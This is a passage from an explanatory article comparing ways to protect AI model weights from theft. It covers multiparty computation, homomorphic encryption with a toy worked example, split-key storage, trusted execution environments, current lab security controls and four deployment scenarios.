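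The same device would gain much less against MPC. At one party's server, it would expose only that party's share.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. A toy version shows how. Let the arithmetic wrap around at 101, and let the secret key be 37. To encrypt 12, someone picks a random number, say 20, multiplies it by the key and adds 12:

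20 × 37 + 12 = 752, which wraps around to 45

The ciphertext is the pair (20, 45). To multiply the hidden number by a readable weight of 3, a server multiplies both parts by 3 and gets (60, 34). The person with the key computes 60 × 37, which wraps around to 99, and subtracts it from 34. The result wraps around to 36, which is 3 × 12. Adding two ciphertexts part by part also adds the hidden numbers.

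Anyone who knew one hidden number could work out this toy key. Real schemes use keys made of thousands of numbers and add a small random error to each ciphertext. The errors grow with every multiplication, so the server can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row before it has to refresh the ciphertext, which is slow.

The user usually holds the key. In EncFormer, Zhu and colleagues give the client the secret key, while the server holds the weights in readable form. This hides the prompt but doesn't stop a thief with access to the server from copying the weights.

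To protect the weights, the owner has to encrypt them before sending them to the server. The server then multiplies encrypted weights by encrypted activations, which is harder than multiplying by readable weights. Encryption also makes the weights take up more space. With illustrative but realistic settings, a 16-megabyte ciphertext holds 32,768 weights, or 500 bytes each. A model with 7 billion weights would take up 3.5 terabytes, compared with 56 gigabytes for a share under MPC.

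Someone still has to decrypt the answer, and that person's key can also decrypt the weights. The owner can reduce this risk by splitting the key so that no single party sees all of it. In the toy example, party A could hold 60 and party B 78, which add up to 37 after wrapping around. To decrypt (20, 45), A computes 20 × 60, which wraps around to 89, and B computes 20 × 78, which wraps around to 45. These results add up to 33 after wrapping around, and subtracting 33 from 45 gives the answer, 12. In a real system, each party also adds some noise so that its result doesn't reveal its part of the key.

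This approach depends on the same non-collusion assumption as MPC. If both parties are compromised, a thief who also has the encrypted file can read the model. Unlike in MPC, the parties work only when an answer needs decrypting, so they don't exchange messages throughout every layer. Because the encryption itself doesn't reveal tampering, they must check that they are decrypting an answer and not the weights, as happens in Sperling and Kulkarni's "Silver Platter" attack.

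Speed is the main obstacle to running models under encryption. CryptoTensors (Zhu et al.) cites work in which one fully encrypted pass through a model with about 100 million weights took several minutes. EncFormer ran BERT-base 1.9 to 3.5 times as fast as two systems that use only homomorphic encryption, partly by using MPC for the nonlinear functions. Both models are far smaller than a frontier model.

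### Encrypting the stored file with a split key

Ordinary encryption is enough for weights that nobody is using. CryptoTensors encrypts each weight matrix with its own key and then encrypts those keys with a master key. A separate key broker service releases the master key only if the request satisfies rules stored in the file. A digital signature protects the rules and the description of the model, and each encrypted matrix has a tag that reveals any changes.

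Zhu and colleagues assume everyone can trust the broker, so an intruder who broke into it could get the master key. An owner could remove this single point of failure by splitting the key with Shamir sharing, for instance among five people, any three of whom can rebuild it. Each share is only about 32 bytes, compared with tens of gigabytes for a share of a whole model, so the holders can refresh their shares in a fraction of a second.

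Splitting the key to an encrypted weight file among several holders protects the weights only until the holders open the file. After that, an intruder on the machine that runs the model can copy the weights without any share of the key. *Tessera* (2026) demonstrates this on a small computer whose processor and GPU share memory. An attacker with administrator access found three small models in memory and copied every byte of their weights, without exploiting any software flaw. Encrypting the files on disk would not have prevented this, because the attacker copied the weights from memory.

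Anyone who rebuilds the master key can keep a copy. Refreshing the shares doesn't invalidate that copy, so the owner has to encrypt the file again under a new key and destroy the old version.

### What labs do now

Most of RAND's recommendations in 2024 were about ordinary security. RAND advised labs to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and make it harder to copy weights through the model's interfaces. It also recommended insider-threat programmes and having outside teams test the defences. RAND recommended TEEs, under the name "confidential computing", but not MPC.

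Labs have adopted some of these measures. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had protected its most capable model with more than 100 security controls. These included two-person approval for access to weights, restrictions on which programs staff computers can run, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had restricted which staff could learn about sensitive projects, moved some of its technology to offline systems, and blocked internet connections that nobody had explicitly approved. The 2026 reviews still placed both companies at or just below level 3.

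Limits on outgoing data work well for language models because their answers are much smaller than their weights. If a data centre can send out only 1 megabyte per second, copying a 2-terabyte model takes 23 days, but the same link can carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text per second. A thief who first compresses the weights to 4 bits each still needs nearly 6 days, which gives the lab time to notice.

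MPC makes this defence harder to use. On the earlier estimate, each server sends the other about 94 megabytes per token, so one token would take a minute and a half under the same limit. With no limit, an intruder could hide a 56-gigabyte share in the traffic that about 600 tokens normally produce. The operators can partly solve this by letting each server send large amounts of data only to the other server.

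Two-person approval resembles secret sharing in that one dishonest employee can't gain access alone. But it usually relies on software to check for both approvals, and an intruder who controls that software can skip the check. With a split key, the second person's share is mathematically necessary.

### Combining the methods

The simplest combination is to run each MPC party inside a TEE. Someone who breaks into a server's ordinary software then doesn't get that server's share, and the other parties can use attestation to check that the server is running the agreed program. The TEE adds a few percent of overhead, which is very little compared with the overhead of MPC.

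The combination is stronger if the parties use chips from different makers. If one party runs on Intel and the other on AMD, Mior exposes only the AMD party's share. But TEE.fail works on both makers' processors, so someone with physical access to both sites could still get both shares. If both parties use NVIDIA GPUs, a flaw in those GPUs could also expose both shares.

TEEs can also prepare the one-time random material, as in the VIGOR-DFA design. This makes MPC much faster but means trusting the hardware with the masks.

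A much faster combination uses secret sharing only for the key. The owner encrypts the weights and splits the key among several organisations. Each organisation checks the TEE's attestation report before sending its share to the TEE, which rebuilds the key and runs the model at nearly full speed. Any organisation can stop the service from starting by withholding its share. After startup, the TEE has the whole model, and the organisations can control individual requests only if the program inside the TEE checks for their approval.

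Forged attestation is the greatest danger in this design, because every organisation would send its share to the attacker's machine in good faith. The organisations can reduce the risk by releasing shares only to chips they have registered, in locations they have inspected.

Using MPC for a small critical part of the model is less promising. The owner could split the part that SLIP keeps on a trusted machine among several MPC parties. One break-in would no longer reveal that part, but the untrusted machine would still hold most of the weights, and the owner would still rely on the unproven assumption that a thief can't reconstruct the rest.

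Some combinations of these methods protect the prompt more than the weights. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Talaria, in which a TEE acting for the customer handles the prompt, softmax and normalisation. The TEE sends masked activations to the provider's ordinary GPUs, which hold readable weights and do the large multiplications. Anyone who breaks into those GPUs can copy the model. The TEE also sees the true input and output of each multiplication, so a customer who broke into it could solve for the weights with linear equations. Talaria relies on attestation and restricted software to prevent this.

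### The methods side by side

| Method | Whom or what the owner must trust | What one breach yields | Protection against tampering | Speed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with full secret sharing | No attacker controls more than t parties | One party's random-looking share | Strong, with authentication codes | Tens to hundreds of times slower, with published tests only up to 13 billion weights for dense models | Research systems |
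| TEE | The chip makers and all the software inside | The whole model | Good until someone breaks the TEE or forges its attestation | 1–3% slower at best, up to 40% if badly configured | Commercial products |
| Homomorphic encryption with encrypted weights and a split key | No attacker controls more than t key holders | Encrypted weights, or one share of the key | None without extra checks | Minutes per pass at about 100 million weights | Research systems |
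| Encrypted storage with a split key | The key holders and every machine that opens the file | Encrypted weights from storage, or the whole model from a running server | Detects changes to the stored file | Normal | Standard tools |
| Ordinary access controls | Staff and the systems that check permissions | The whole model, if the intruder reaches a serving machine and gets the data out | Depends on approvals, logs and backups | Close to normal | In use at the leading labs |

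### Four cases

A lab that serves a frontier model to the public should use TEEs together with ordinary controls. MPC is too slow, since on the earlier estimate a 10,000-token answer from a model with only 7 billion weights would take more than 13 hours. The lab should run the TEEs in buildings it guards itself, because the vendors don't promise to stop physical attacks. It should also limit outgoing data, so that an attacker who breaks a TEE can't immediately copy out the whole model, and require shares of the key from several people before a new server can load the weights. These measures would make theft harder, but the attacks of 2025 and 2026 suggest that they wouldn't reliably stop a state that can get someone into the building.

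MPC is a realistic choice for a small, valuable model that answers a few hundred queries a day, such as a bank's fraud detector about the size of BERT-base. Mosformer needs about 135 seconds per query, including preparation and checks for tampering, so one set of three servers could handle 500 queries in just under 19 hours. Any two of the three servers could rebuild the model, so three independent organisations should run them, each inside a TEE if possible. The bank should also return only a verdict, because an outsider can imitate a small model from relatively few detailed answers.

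Suppose two rival companies jointly own a model that neither may run or copy alone. For a small model, additive sharing with authentication codes fits well, because each company can veto any query and detect cheating by the other. A large model would need a TEE, with the key split between the companies and a program inside that runs only requests signed by both. The machine would be safer in a neutral data centre that both can inspect than at either company, since the host would have both a motive to attack it and the physical access to do so. The companies would then have to trust the chip makers, which they might accept more easily than trusting each other.

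Archived weights don't need MPC, because nobody is computing with them. The owner can encrypt the file, keep a few offline copies, and split the key among five people in different places, any three of whom can restore it. They should rehearse restoring the key occasionally, since losing three shares would mean losing the model. A thief who copies the encrypted file can keep it until someone breaks the cipher, and re-encrypting the original won't protect the stolen copy. If the weights have to stay secret for decades, the owner can secret-share the file itself using true random numbers. At 16 bits per weight, each share is as large as the original file, and no future advance in code-breaking would make a single share readable.
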